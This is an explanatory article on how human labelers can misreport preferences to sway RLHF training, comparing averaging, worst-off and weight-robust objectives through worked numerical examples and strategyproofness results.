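# Strategic misreporting of preferences when AI training aims to be fair or robust

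## How feedback from many people becomes one training objective

Strategic misreporting of preferences happens when a person whose feedback helps train an AI model expresses preferences they do not hold so that the resulting model will suit them better. Voting theorists have studied the same behavior in elections since at least the 1970s. It arises in AI training because developers train language models on the judgments of many people who disagree, and usually produce a single model for all of them. Someone therefore has to choose a method for combining the conflicting judgments into one training objective. Nearly every such method gives each person some influence over the result, and a person may get a better result for themselves by exaggerating than by being honest.

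A *labeler* is a person, or a group treated as one, whose feedback is used in training. A labeler's *report* is the set of preferences expressed by that feedback, which may differ from the labeler's true preferences.

### From comparisons to a model

The usual way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model that has already learned to predict text on answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores any answer to any prompt. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

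Each comparison in the middle stage provides only one bit of information, which of two answers the labeler preferred. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the labeler preferred the second. Developers collect preferences in this form because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The practice continues. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a database of company policies, quotes Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8 on workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

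To get from bits to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that a labeler attaches a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

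When two responses have equal rewards, the labeler is equally likely to pick either. With a reward gap of 1, they pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. So in this model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference.

Most of the theory on misreporting adds one more assumption, that rewards are linear. The computer represents each prompt and response by a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

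$$r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle.$$

The vector $\theta$, called the *reward parameter*, measures how much a labeler values each feature. In a toy case the features might be brevity and caution, and $\theta=(1,0)$ would describe someone who cares only about brevity. In real systems the features come from inside a language model (4,096 of them for Mistral 7B) and have no such names. Linearity makes $\theta$ easy to estimate, using ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

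In the last stage the developer looks for a *policy* $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The policy should earn a high expected reward without straying far from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the distance between the two policies, and $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the fitted reward is imperfect, and a policy optimized too strongly for it will exploit its errors. The arguments about incentives depend little on this penalty, so the formulas below omit it.

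### Pooling the labelers, or keeping them apart

The standard pipeline pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward to them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. When the disagreements are real, fitting the reward amounts to holding a vote. With unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to a random alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about pooling and adds that pooling can create incentives to report strategically.

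A designer who wants to protect particular people needs to know who wants what, and the pooled data may not contain that. Suppose each labeler compares two responses once, and the choices split evenly. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the data would look the same if everybody were indifferent or if half loved the first response and hated the second while the other half felt the reverse. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart.

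Hence the setup that Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use. There are $k$ labelers. Each one receives a fixed list of $n$ pairs and labels them, and the algorithm fits a separate reward parameter $\hat\theta_i$ to each labeler $i$'s answers by maximum likelihood. Only then does it combine the estimates and choose a policy. A labeler's utility from a policy is the reward they expect from it by their own true parameter $\theta_i^*$:

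$$U_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \theta_i^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle\big],$$

with prompts drawn from the range the model will face and responses drawn from $\pi$. The algorithm cannot see $\theta_i^*$, so in every objective below it has to put the estimate in its place.

### Three objectives

The oldest idea is to maximize *social welfare*, here the average of the labelers' utilities:

$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} U_i(\pi).$$

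When rewards are linear, average welfare equals the utility of one imaginary labeler whose reward parameter is the mean of all the labelers' parameters. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this identity to merge stakeholders' views on who should receive a donor heart.

An average can look good while one person does badly. The *worst-off objective*, also called maximin, looks only at whoever does worst:

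$$\max_\pi \; \min_{i} \; U_i(\pi).$$

The third objective starts from a different worry. A designer may accept that labelers should count in some proportion and not know which. The people in the training data may not match the people who will use the model, or the stakeholders may dispute their shares. So the designer writes down a *weight set* $W$, the range of weights considered possible, and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable weights in it:

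$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w\in W} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(\pi), \qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

*Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) proposed this form for models trained on data from many phones, where the phones that are online and charging during training may not represent the users. Its formula uses losses, which measure how badly a model does, so the maximum and minimum are swapped.

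The other two objectives are special cases of the weight-set objective. If $W$ contains only one point $w^0$, the objective is an average with weights $w^0$, which is the plain average when every weight is $1/k$. If $W$ contains all possible weights, putting all the weight on the labeler with the lowest utility gives the minimum, because a weighted average is never below its smallest entry. The objective is then the worst-off objective.

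Three candidate models and two labelers are enough to see the objectives part ways. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Utility of labeler 1 | Utility of labeler 2 | Average | Lowest weighted sum if labeler 1's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | **12** | 10.4 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 9 | 11.5 | **11** | 9 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

Averaging favors A, the worst-off objective favors C, and a modest amount of doubt about the weights favors B.

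Designers have defined the intermediate set of weights in several ways. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) offers an objective that mixes the average loss under fixed group weights $\mu$, with share $1-\chi$, and the loss of the worst group, with share $\chi$. This is equivalent to taking the worst case over all weights that give each group $g$ at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. As $\chi$ rises from 0 to 1, the set grows from the single point $\mu$ to all possible weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) instead builds its sets from data, using a box between percentiles in one hospital study and a bootstrap interval in another. Its weights apply to competing criteria rather than people, but the mathematics is the same.

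### What comparisons cannot reveal

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to a labeler's reward for every response to a prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. A reward model's "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), and no number of comparisons can determine it.

Adding a constant to one labeler's utilities is harmless for an average with fixed weights, because it raises every policy's score equally, but it is a problem for the worst-off objective. If 20 is added to all of labeler 2's utilities in the table, labeler 2 still makes the same comparisons, but labeler 1 is now the worse off under every model. The worst-off objective then switches from C to A and the weight-set objective switches from B to A, while the average stays with A. Since the labelers' comparisons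 don't determine the constant, the designer partly decides who counts as worst off.

The way features are defined can set the zero point of each labeler's utility without anyone stating it. With linear rewards, utility is zero when the feature vector is zero. Adding the same vector $v$ to every feature vector preserves all utility differences but shifts labeler $i$'s utility by $\langle\theta_i^*,v\rangle$, which differs between labelers. More often, the designer states a *normalization* explicitly. For example, Halpern and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 when they measure welfare.

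The choice of normalization also determines how large one person's rewards are relative to another's, which affects even the average. The heart-transplant work scales each stakeholder's parameter to length 1 and notes that one could instead make its entries sum to 1. Someone who cares about a single feature has the parameter $(1,0)$ either way. Someone who cares equally about two has roughly $(0.71,0.71)$ under the first convention and $(0.5,0.5)$ under the second, so the second gives them less weight in the average even though their preferences are the same.

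### When a rule is strategyproof

A rule is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. To make this exact for RLHF one has to say what a misreport is, and Kleine Buening and colleagues define it through the reward parameter. An honest labeler's labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model with the true parameter $\theta_i^*$. A dishonest labeler picks some other parameter $\tilde\theta_i$ and labels as a person with that parameter would. Write $D_i^*$ and $\tilde D_i$ for the two resulting datasets, $D_{-i}$ for everybody else's data and $\hat\pi$ for the policy the algorithm returns. The algorithm is strategyproof if, for every labeler $i$, every $D_{-i}$ and every $\tilde\theta_i$,

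$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big].$$

The expectations are over the randomness in labeler $i$'s labels, and $U_i$ always uses the true parameter. If the inequality holds only after subtracting a small $\varepsilon$ from the right-hand side, the algorithm is *approximately strategyproof*.

Misreporting is defined over distributions of labels rather than single labels because honest labels contain mistakes. A labeler with a reward gap of 1 between two responses picks the worse one 27% of the time. If they noticed such a mistake and flipped the label, a label-by-label definition would require deciding whether the change was manipulation or a correction. Comparing whole distributions avoids that question.

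In this model, however, labelers exaggerate by choosing too consistently. A labeler with a gap of 1 who wants to claim a gap of 3 picks the better response 95% of the time instead of 73%. Someone who never slips would therefore look like a person with very strong preferences, although people don't ordinarily call that lying. The definition also leaves out labels that no reward parameter would tend to produce, such as a deliberate cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

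Kleine Buening and colleagues give small examples in which one labeler gains by misreporting under existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, which is built on the worst-off objective. A theorem about voting suggests that the problem is not limited to particular methods.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved independently by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, applies to rules that use voters' rankings of the alternatives to pick one winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, the only such rule under which no voter can ever gain by misreporting is a dictatorship, where one fixed voter always gets their first choice. Every other rule of this kind sometimes rewards misreporting, as plurality voting does when a voter abandons a hopeless favorite for a tolerable second choice.

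Gibbard later showed that lotteries help only a little, because any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed alternatives. The best-known such rule is *random dictatorship*, which picks a labeler at random, with odds fixed in advance, and follows that labeler's preferences.

The theorem shows only that in some situation, some voter gains by misreporting. It doesn't establish how often such situations arise or whether the voter would recognize one. It also assumes that any ranking is possible. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* covers the classic exception, in which voters' preferences have a single peak along a line and taking a median is strategyproof. For labelers without such restrictions, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the theorem to RLHF and derive a lower bound on the welfare that any strategyproof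 algorithm must sacrifice.

### Errors, sabotage and gaming a classifier

Three other things can make training data misleading, and the remedies for them differ.

Random error is the most common reason that feedback misstates a labeler's preferences. The Stanford chapter lists fatigue, distraction and habit as causes, and cites doctors whose prescribing drifts over the day as they tire. Such errors can look like real preferences. Someone who sees little difference between two responses and someone who barely looked will both choose almost at random, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) observes that the standard Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap. But a tired labeler, unlike a strategic one, isn't trying to push the model in any direction. More data also helps average out ordinary noise, whereas extra comparisons from a strategic labeler only make the estimate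 of their false preferences more precise.

A saboteur has an aim, which may be simply to do damage. Researchers studying corrupted feedback typically assume that an attacker has altered some fraction of the data, for example by flipping preferences, and look for algorithms that still work under the worst such attack. A strategic labeler, by contrast, wants a model that is good by their own standards. The designer can therefore change the rule for combining feedback until honesty serves the labeler best, which would be useless against a saboteur.

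The third case, *strategic classification*, has a confusingly similar name. Here people change their own features, at a cost, to get a better decision about themselves. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) gives the example of a student whose family can pay for a tutor and who raises a test score without becoming much readier for college. In the paper's model, the classifier is chosen first, and people then weigh the value of a favorable decision (set at 1) against the cost of changing, so nobody incurs a cost above 1. The objective also protects the worst-off group, by minimizing the largest group error rate, and the two literatures share much of their vocabulary. But labelers act before training, can misreport at no cost in the basic model, and are trying to influence one policy that everybody shares.

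## The view that objectives for the worst-off reward exaggerated complaints

The case for a worst-off objective begins with what pooled training does to minorities. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave the version that later work builds on. Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons and a developer fits one reward model to all of them. The model then learns a blend of the groups' choice probabilities, $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$, which may describe nobody. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the fitted reward parameter $\theta$ stays at least a certain distance from the group's own parameter $\theta_u$:

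$$\|\theta-\theta_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. The bound is larger for small groups and for unusual ones, and collecting more data from the same mix of people doesn't lower it.

In one experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different tastes, and a single reward model was trained on their combined choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the first group rose slightly, from 67% to 72%. The model became less accurate for the minority even though nobody had misreported their preferences.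 *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and adds that repairs after deployment treat only the symptoms, because the harm arises when the developer sets up the learning objective.

Separate reward models don't fully solve the problem, because the developer still wants one policy for everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues choose that policy using the worst-off objective, which they take from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory.

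MaxMin-RLHF puts the rule into practice in two stages. The first sorts people into groups, because the developer often doesn't know who belongs to which. The algorithm starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each person to the model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. The second stage trains the policy in small steps. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's utility from the current policy and updates the policy toward only the reward of the group with the lowest utility.

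On one pair of simulated groups, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the untrained base model's 57.5% of the time when judging by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on a pooled reward with a ten-to-one mix of users scored 55% and 45%. That comparison overstates MaxMin's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues had fitted their separate reward models to an even mix. Pooling with an even mix scored 56% and 52%, and on the two other pairs of groups MaxMin's lead over even pooling was under three points, on a test of only 50 prompts. The experiments are much better evidence that pooling fails small groups than that MaxMin works well.

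Later researchers have pursued the same aim with a different method. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) call MaxMin-RLHF the "de-facto framework" for fairness between groups, but find that it does badly when the worst-off group is also small. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's data, so a small group gets a poor estimate. When they repeated an experiment in which a majority wants positive movie reviews and a minority wants short ones, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before it did roughly as well as the majority. Their method uses everyone's data to learn the features of preference that all groups share, and uses each group's data only to learn how that group weights those features. This raised win rates by up to 20%.

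Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, object that attending only to the lowest group reduces overall alignment too much. They give every group some weight, with more for groups that have been doing badly. On opinion surveys, this improved the worst group's result by up to 28% over averaging, and in most configurations overall alignment was higher than when only the lowest group counted. These are still research methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists MaxMin-RLHF among the alternatives to pooling and says that some of the connections to social choice fall short of "settled practice".

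### How a labeler gains by seeming worse off

The incentive objection applies to the step where the algorithm identifies the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF identifies this group from people's own feedback, and the choice of group determines the next update. A labeler can therefore gain influence by appearing worse off than they are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two labelers and two actions. Labeler 1's true parameter is $(1,0)$, so they care only about the first feature. Labeler 2's is $(1/2,1/2)$, so they care about both equally. Action $a$ has features $(1/2,1/2)$ and action $b$ has $(3/4,0)$. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume enough data to recover every reported parameter exactly, and they omit the penalty for straying from the reference model.

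Labeler 2's utility is $1/2$ from $a$ and $3/8$ from $b$. The table gives the utilities the algorithm computes for labeler 1 under three possible reports. The lower of the two labelers' utilities determines the choice.

| Labeler 1's report | Labeler 1's apparent utility from $a$ | Labeler 1's apparent utility from $b$ | Lowest utility under $a$ | Lowest utility under $b$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
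| $(1,0)$, the truth | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | $a$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 | $b$ |
| $(1/2,0)$ | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | $b$ |

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the report $(1,-1)$, in which labeler 1 claims to dislike the second feature, though they are actually indifferent to it. Action $a$ contains that feature, so it now seems to give labeler 1 zero utility, and the algorithm switches to $b$. Labeler 1's true utility rises from $1/2$ to $3/4$, while labeler 2's falls from $1/2$ to $3/8$.

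A language model usually chooses among its responses at random, so the example should also allow the policy to mix the two actions. If it plays $b$ with probability $p$, labeler 1 appears to get $3p/4$ and labeler 2 gets $1/2-p/8$. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $p=4/7$. Labeler 1's true utility is then $1/2+p/4=9/14$, so the gain shrinks from $1/4$ to $1/7$.

Randomizing reduces the gain from this lie but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because labeler 1 can choose a better lie. If they report $(1/2,0)$, half their true parameter, they appear to get $1/4+p/8$ and labeler 2 gets $1/2-p/8$. The first is lower for every $p$ below 1, so the algorithm raises $p$ to 1 and labeler 1 gets the full gain of $1/4$ again. This is an odd sort of exaggeration, because labeler 1 gains by answering as though they cared less. In the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeler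 1 would pick $b$ over $a$ 56% of the time, and one who reports $(1/2,0)$ picks it 53% of the time.

### Five people on a line

A second example shows how much one person can move the outcome when many others disagree. Five people must agree on a single number, such as how cautious a model should be, and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal point. Four have an ideal point of 0, and the fifth has an ideal point of 1 but reports 2.

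| Rule | Outcome with honest reports | Outcome when the fifth person reports 2 | Fifth person's true distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.4 | falls from 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 0.5 | 1 | falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | stays at 1 |

The worst-off rule picks the midpoint because that minimizes the largest distance between any person and the outcome. Under this rule, the fifth person gets exactly what they want, and the other four end up twice as far from the outcome as before.

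The rules differ in their *leverage*, meaning how far the outcome moves when one labeler's report moves by one unit. The fifth person has a leverage of $1/5$ under the mean, $1/2$ under the midpoint and zero under the median. If 999 people stood at 0 instead of four, the leverage would drop to $1/1000$ under the mean but stay at $1/2$ under the midpoint, so adding people does not dilute an extreme report under the worst-off rule. Exaggeration also helps under the mean, but with five people the fifth would have to report 5 to bring the mean to 1. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) studies exaggeration under the mean for a server that averages estimates from many participants.

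The others can retaliate. If one of the four at 0 reports $-2$, the midpoint returns to 0, and the fifth person can answer by reporting 4. Without limits on the reports, this can continue indefinitely. With limits, it ends when one person reports the lowest allowed number and another reports the highest, so the outcome depends on the form's limits rather than on how far apart the people were. The outcome is 0 if the form accepts numbers from $-3$ to 3, and 1 if it accepts numbers from $-2$ to 4.

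### Lowering the level and distorting the shape

Labelers can make themselves look worse off than they are in two ways, and the type of feedback a developer collects affects which are possible. They can lower the *level* of their reported utility by subtracting the same amount for every response, or distort its *shape* by changing the differences between responses. The fifth person on the line distorts the shape, since reporting an ideal point of 2 means claiming to prefer 2 over 1.

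Level exaggeration works where developers collect ratings, which Halpern and colleagues list among the forms of feedback in use. In the earlier table, labeler 1's utilities from models A, B and C were 20, 14 and 10, and labeler 2's were 4, 9 and 10, so the worst-off objective favored C. If labeler 1 subtracts 12 from every rating and reports 8, 2 and $-2$, the lowest ratings become 4, 2 and $-2$. The objective then favors A, and labeler 1's true utility doubles from 10 to 20. A scale that stops at zero wouldn't prevent this, because reporting 8, 2 and 0 has the same effect. If the objective were the average rating, subtracting 12 from every rating would lower all three models' scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

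Lowering one's reported utility level is also a safe lie. Apart from ties, subtracting a larger constant never leaves the labeler with a worse outcome, because it only makes the choice of policy depend more on their utility and less on everyone else's. So labeler 1 doesn't need to know what the others want. If the subtraction is large enough to make labeler 1's reported utility the lowest under every possible policy, the algorithm maximizes labeler 1's utility alone, which makes labeler 1 a dictator. Distorting the shape of one's reported utility is riskier. In the example on the line, a report of 4 would have moved the midpoint to 2, farther from the fifth person's ideal than the honest outcome.

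When everyone lowers their ratings, the objective no longer protects anyone. Suppose both labelers give their favorite model a rating of 1 and the other two 0, and the policy may randomize. The lottery that maximizes the lower of the two expected ratings is a coin flip between A and C, which is random dictatorship. Labeler 2, who was already harder to please, loses the most, with expected utility falling from 10 under honest ratings to 7.

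Methods that soften the minimum can still reward low ratings. In the system that Srewa and colleagues built, each group scores the model's answers between 0 and 1 on its own machines and returns only the scores. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores and gives group $g$ a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. Suppose two groups would both honestly return 0.7 on every question. If one returns 0.55 instead, its weight rises from 50% to about 82%. The server uses a plain average when the groups' scores are nearly equal, but this gap is just wide enough to turn the weighting on. Software computes the scores from examples that each group holds, so a group would have to alter the software or the examples to lower its scores.

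A developer can block pure level shifts by rescaling each person's ratings, for instance to run from 0 to 1, or by collecting only comparisons. People can still misreport the shape of their preferences or, less obviously, exploit the zero point set by the definition of the features.

Halving the parameter worked for labeler 1 in the counterexample because of that zero point. Both actions gave positive utility, so halving the parameter halved both utilities and made labeler 1 look worse off. Subtracting $(1,1)$ from both feature vectors changes nobody's preferences, but labeler 1's true utilities from $a$ and $b$ become $-1/2$ and $-1/4$, and labeler 2's become $-1/2$ and $-5/8$. If the policy must choose one action, honest reports still lead to $a$. Halving the parameter no longer changes that choice, but doubling it to $(2,0)$ lowers labeler 1's apparent utility from $a$ to $-1$ and moves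 the choice to $b$. Whether a labeler gains by feigning weak preferences or strong ones thus depends on where zero is set, a convention that the labeler may never see.

A result by Mukherjee and colleagues fits the first of these cases. For each group, they consider a distribution over responses in which a response's probability grows exponentially with the group's reward for it. In their setting, the group with the lowest reward has the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. Weak preferences produce an even spread, so a group that answered its comparisons almost at random could be mistaken for the one most in need of help, even if it was only indifferent or pretending to be.

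### Why false grievances don't discredit real ones

A defender of the worst-off objective can accept all of these examples, because the fact that some people can fake grievances doesn't show that real ones should be ignored. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the minority fared badly under pooling even though every label was honest, so a developer who returns to pooling to avoid false reports would also bring back that harm to the minority.

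The counterexample lends this reply some support. When labeler 1's lie moves the choice from $a$ to $b$, the two labelers' average utility rises from $1/2$ to $9/16$, so the lie did some good by the standard of average welfare. The lowest utility falls from $1/2$ to $3/8$, but anyone who thinks the outcome got worse is already giving some priority to the person who has least. The line example is less favorable to the reply, since the lie there raises the total distance from 2.5 to 4 and doubles the largest distance.

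Concern for the worst-off also makes false claims more serious, because they displace the people the objective is meant to protect. MaxMin-RLHF updates the policy for only one group at a time, so a group that successfully feigns hardship takes updates away from a group in real need. The algorithm also sorts people by their answers, so a majority member who gives some of the minority's answers may be placed in the minority's cluster and shift that cluster's estimated reward. If the cluster is small, a few such people could shift the estimate substantially.

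So the reply successfully defends the goal, but the developer still needs a better way to find out who is badly off. One option is to measure disadvantage by something other than the person's own answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this at an earlier stage, when deciding whose opinions to collect. An AI simulator first predicts everyone's choices from their profiles, and other models estimate how wrong those predictions are for each person. The algorithm then spends a limited budget of human labels where they add most to a welfare function that favors poorly predicted people. One parameter, $\rho$, sets how strongly it favors them, and a sufficiently negative value makes the best allocation the max-min one. At the tested value of $\rho=-5$, an equal improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose preferences the data represent with a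 score of 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, this approach closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between policies trained only on simulated labels and policies trained only on true ones. The algorithm chooses whom to ask before seeing any answers, so nobody can get chosen by answering falsely. People can still answer falsely once chosen, and the final policy may serve someone badly even if the data describe their preferences perfectly.

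Another possibility is to compare each group with what it could have had. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider models that know which groups a user belongs to and can respond differently to each. For every group at once, they bound the ratio between the welfare that the group would get from its own best fixed lottery over responses and the welfare it actually gets. As data accumulate, the bound approaches

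$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ measures how reliably people's choices follow them. At $\beta=3$ the bound is about 1.66, so each group gets at least 60% of its benchmark. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's ratio was 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that gives everybody the same lottery.

Their algorithm learns only from which response wins each comparison and never ranks the groups by how unhappy they seem, so a group gains nothing by seeming unhappier. Labelers could still misstate which response they prefer, and the welfare guarantee assumes that they don't. The approach also requires giving up the single shared policy, which a developer can't do when everyone has to live with the same decision. In that case, the developer can either limit how much weight any complaint can attract, by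 guarding only against weights between the average and the worst-off, or look for another rule that serves the worst-off without rewarding exaggeration.

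## The view that averaging rewards exaggeration too

A developer who gave up the worst-off objective and went back to averaging would still face exaggeration, because average welfare depends on how strongly each labeler cares, and the developer learns that only from the labelers. A defender of the worst-off objective can therefore reply that if nearly every way of combining preferences rewards some exaggeration, the incentive objection gives no special reason to drop the objectives that protect minorities.

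Kleine Buening and colleagues provide the evidence for this reply with a variant of their earlier example. Actions $a$ and $b$ have the same features as before, $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(3/4,0)$. Labeler 1 again has the parameter $(1,0)$, but labeler 2 now has $(0,1)$ and cares only about the second feature. The rule is Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method that maximizes a cautious estimate of the labelers' combined utility. With unlimited data the caution has no effect, so the method picks the action with the highest total utility. Maximizing the average gives the same choice, since the average is half the total.

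| Labeler 1's report | Apparent total utility from $a$ | Apparent total utility from $b$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the truth | 1 | 3/4 | $a$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | $b$ |
| $(3,0)$ | 2 | 9/4 | $b$ |
| $(1/2,0)$ | 3/4 | 3/8 | $a$ |
| $(0.6,-0.8)$ | 0.40 | 0.45 | $b$ |

Honest reports lead to $a$, which gives each labeler $1/2$. Kleine Buening and colleagues have labeler 1 report $(1,-1)$, pretending to dislike the feature that labeler 2 wants. The rule then picks $b$. Labeler 1's true utility rises to $3/4$, labeler 2's falls to zero, and average welfare falls from $1/2$ to $3/8$.

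Labeler 1 can also get their way without feigning a dislike, by overstating their real preference, as long as they more than double it. An honest labeler 1 picks $b$ over $a$ in 56% of comparisons, and one who picks it slightly more than 62% of the time gets their way. Unlike under the worst-off objective, the zero point of the features has no effect here, and labeler 1 never gains by feigning weaker preferences. Letting the policy randomize doesn't reduce the effect of exaggeration, because average welfare is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy puts all the probability on one action unless there is a tie.

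Overstating everything in proportion is also a safe lie. Write $u(x)$ for the labeler's true utility from outcome $x$ and $V(x)$ for the total that everybody else reports. Suppose the rule picks $x$ when the labeler multiplies their utility by $c$, and $y$ when they multiply it by a larger number $c'$. Then

$$c\,u(x)+V(x)\ge c\,u(y)+V(y), \qquad c'u(y)+V(y)\ge c'u(x)+V(x).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(c'-c)\,(u(y)-u(x))\ge 0$, so the labeler is never worse off with the larger multiple. They can exaggerate this way without knowing anything about the other labelers, just as someone facing the worst-off objective can safely lower all their ratings.

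A developer can block exaggeration by scaling every reported parameter to the same length, as in the heart-transplant work, but labelers can still lie about direction. The last report in the table, $(0.6,-0.8)$, has length 1, the same as labeler 1's true parameter, and still gets $b$ chosen. But labeler 1 has to know which feature labeler 2 wants to find this report.

### One false report against many honest ones

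It is not very surprising that one of two labelers can swing the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the much stronger claim that a single strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare" however many honest labelers there are.

Their construction uses three features. Let $B$ be the longest reward parameter that the algorithm accepts and $L$ the longest possible feature vector. Labeler 1 cares only about the second feature, with parameter $(0,1,0)$. The other $k-1$ labelers care only about the first, each with parameter $(B/(k-1),0,0)$. Nobody cares about the third. The two actions have the features

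$$\phi(a)=\big(\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2},\,0,\,0\big), \qquad \phi(b)=\big(0,\;\varepsilon,\;\sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. So $a$ is full of what the majority wants, while $b$ has a trace of what labeler 1 wants and a great deal of the feature that nobody values.

Under honest reports the rule picks $a$. If labeler 1 instead reports $(0,0,B)$, claiming to care intensely about the third feature, the apparent total from $b$ becomes $B\sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}$. This is slightly more than the $B\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2}$ from $a$, so the rule switches to $b$. Labeler 1 gains $\varepsilon$, and the other labelers lose everything they got from $a$.

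Suppose there are 101 labelers, $B$ and $L$ are both 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The true total falls from about 1 to 0.01, a loss of 99%. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

These figures are totals, the measure of welfare used in the proof in the paper's first version. The best total is nearly $BL$, but the best average is only about $BL/k$. Dividing by $k$ changes neither the choice nor the share of welfare lost, so the claim about near-total loss still holds, but the loss looks smaller. In the example with 101 labelers, average welfare was never higher than about 0.01, and each of the hundred honest people lost 0.01, the same amount that the liar gained. Each honest person's preference was so slight that they would have picked $a$ over $b$ 50.25% of the time, and distinguishing that from a coin flip would take more than a hundred thousand comparisons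 per person.

The majority's indifference is essential to the construction. Suppose the rule picks $x$ when everyone is honest and $y$ after one person lies. For $y$ to win, the liar's claimed gain from the switch must be at least as large as the total that the honest labelers lose. The cap on reports limits the claimed gain to $2BL$, so the honest labelers' losses also total at most $2BL$. If the lie benefits the person who tells it, average welfare can fall by no more than

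$$\frac{2BL}{k}.$$

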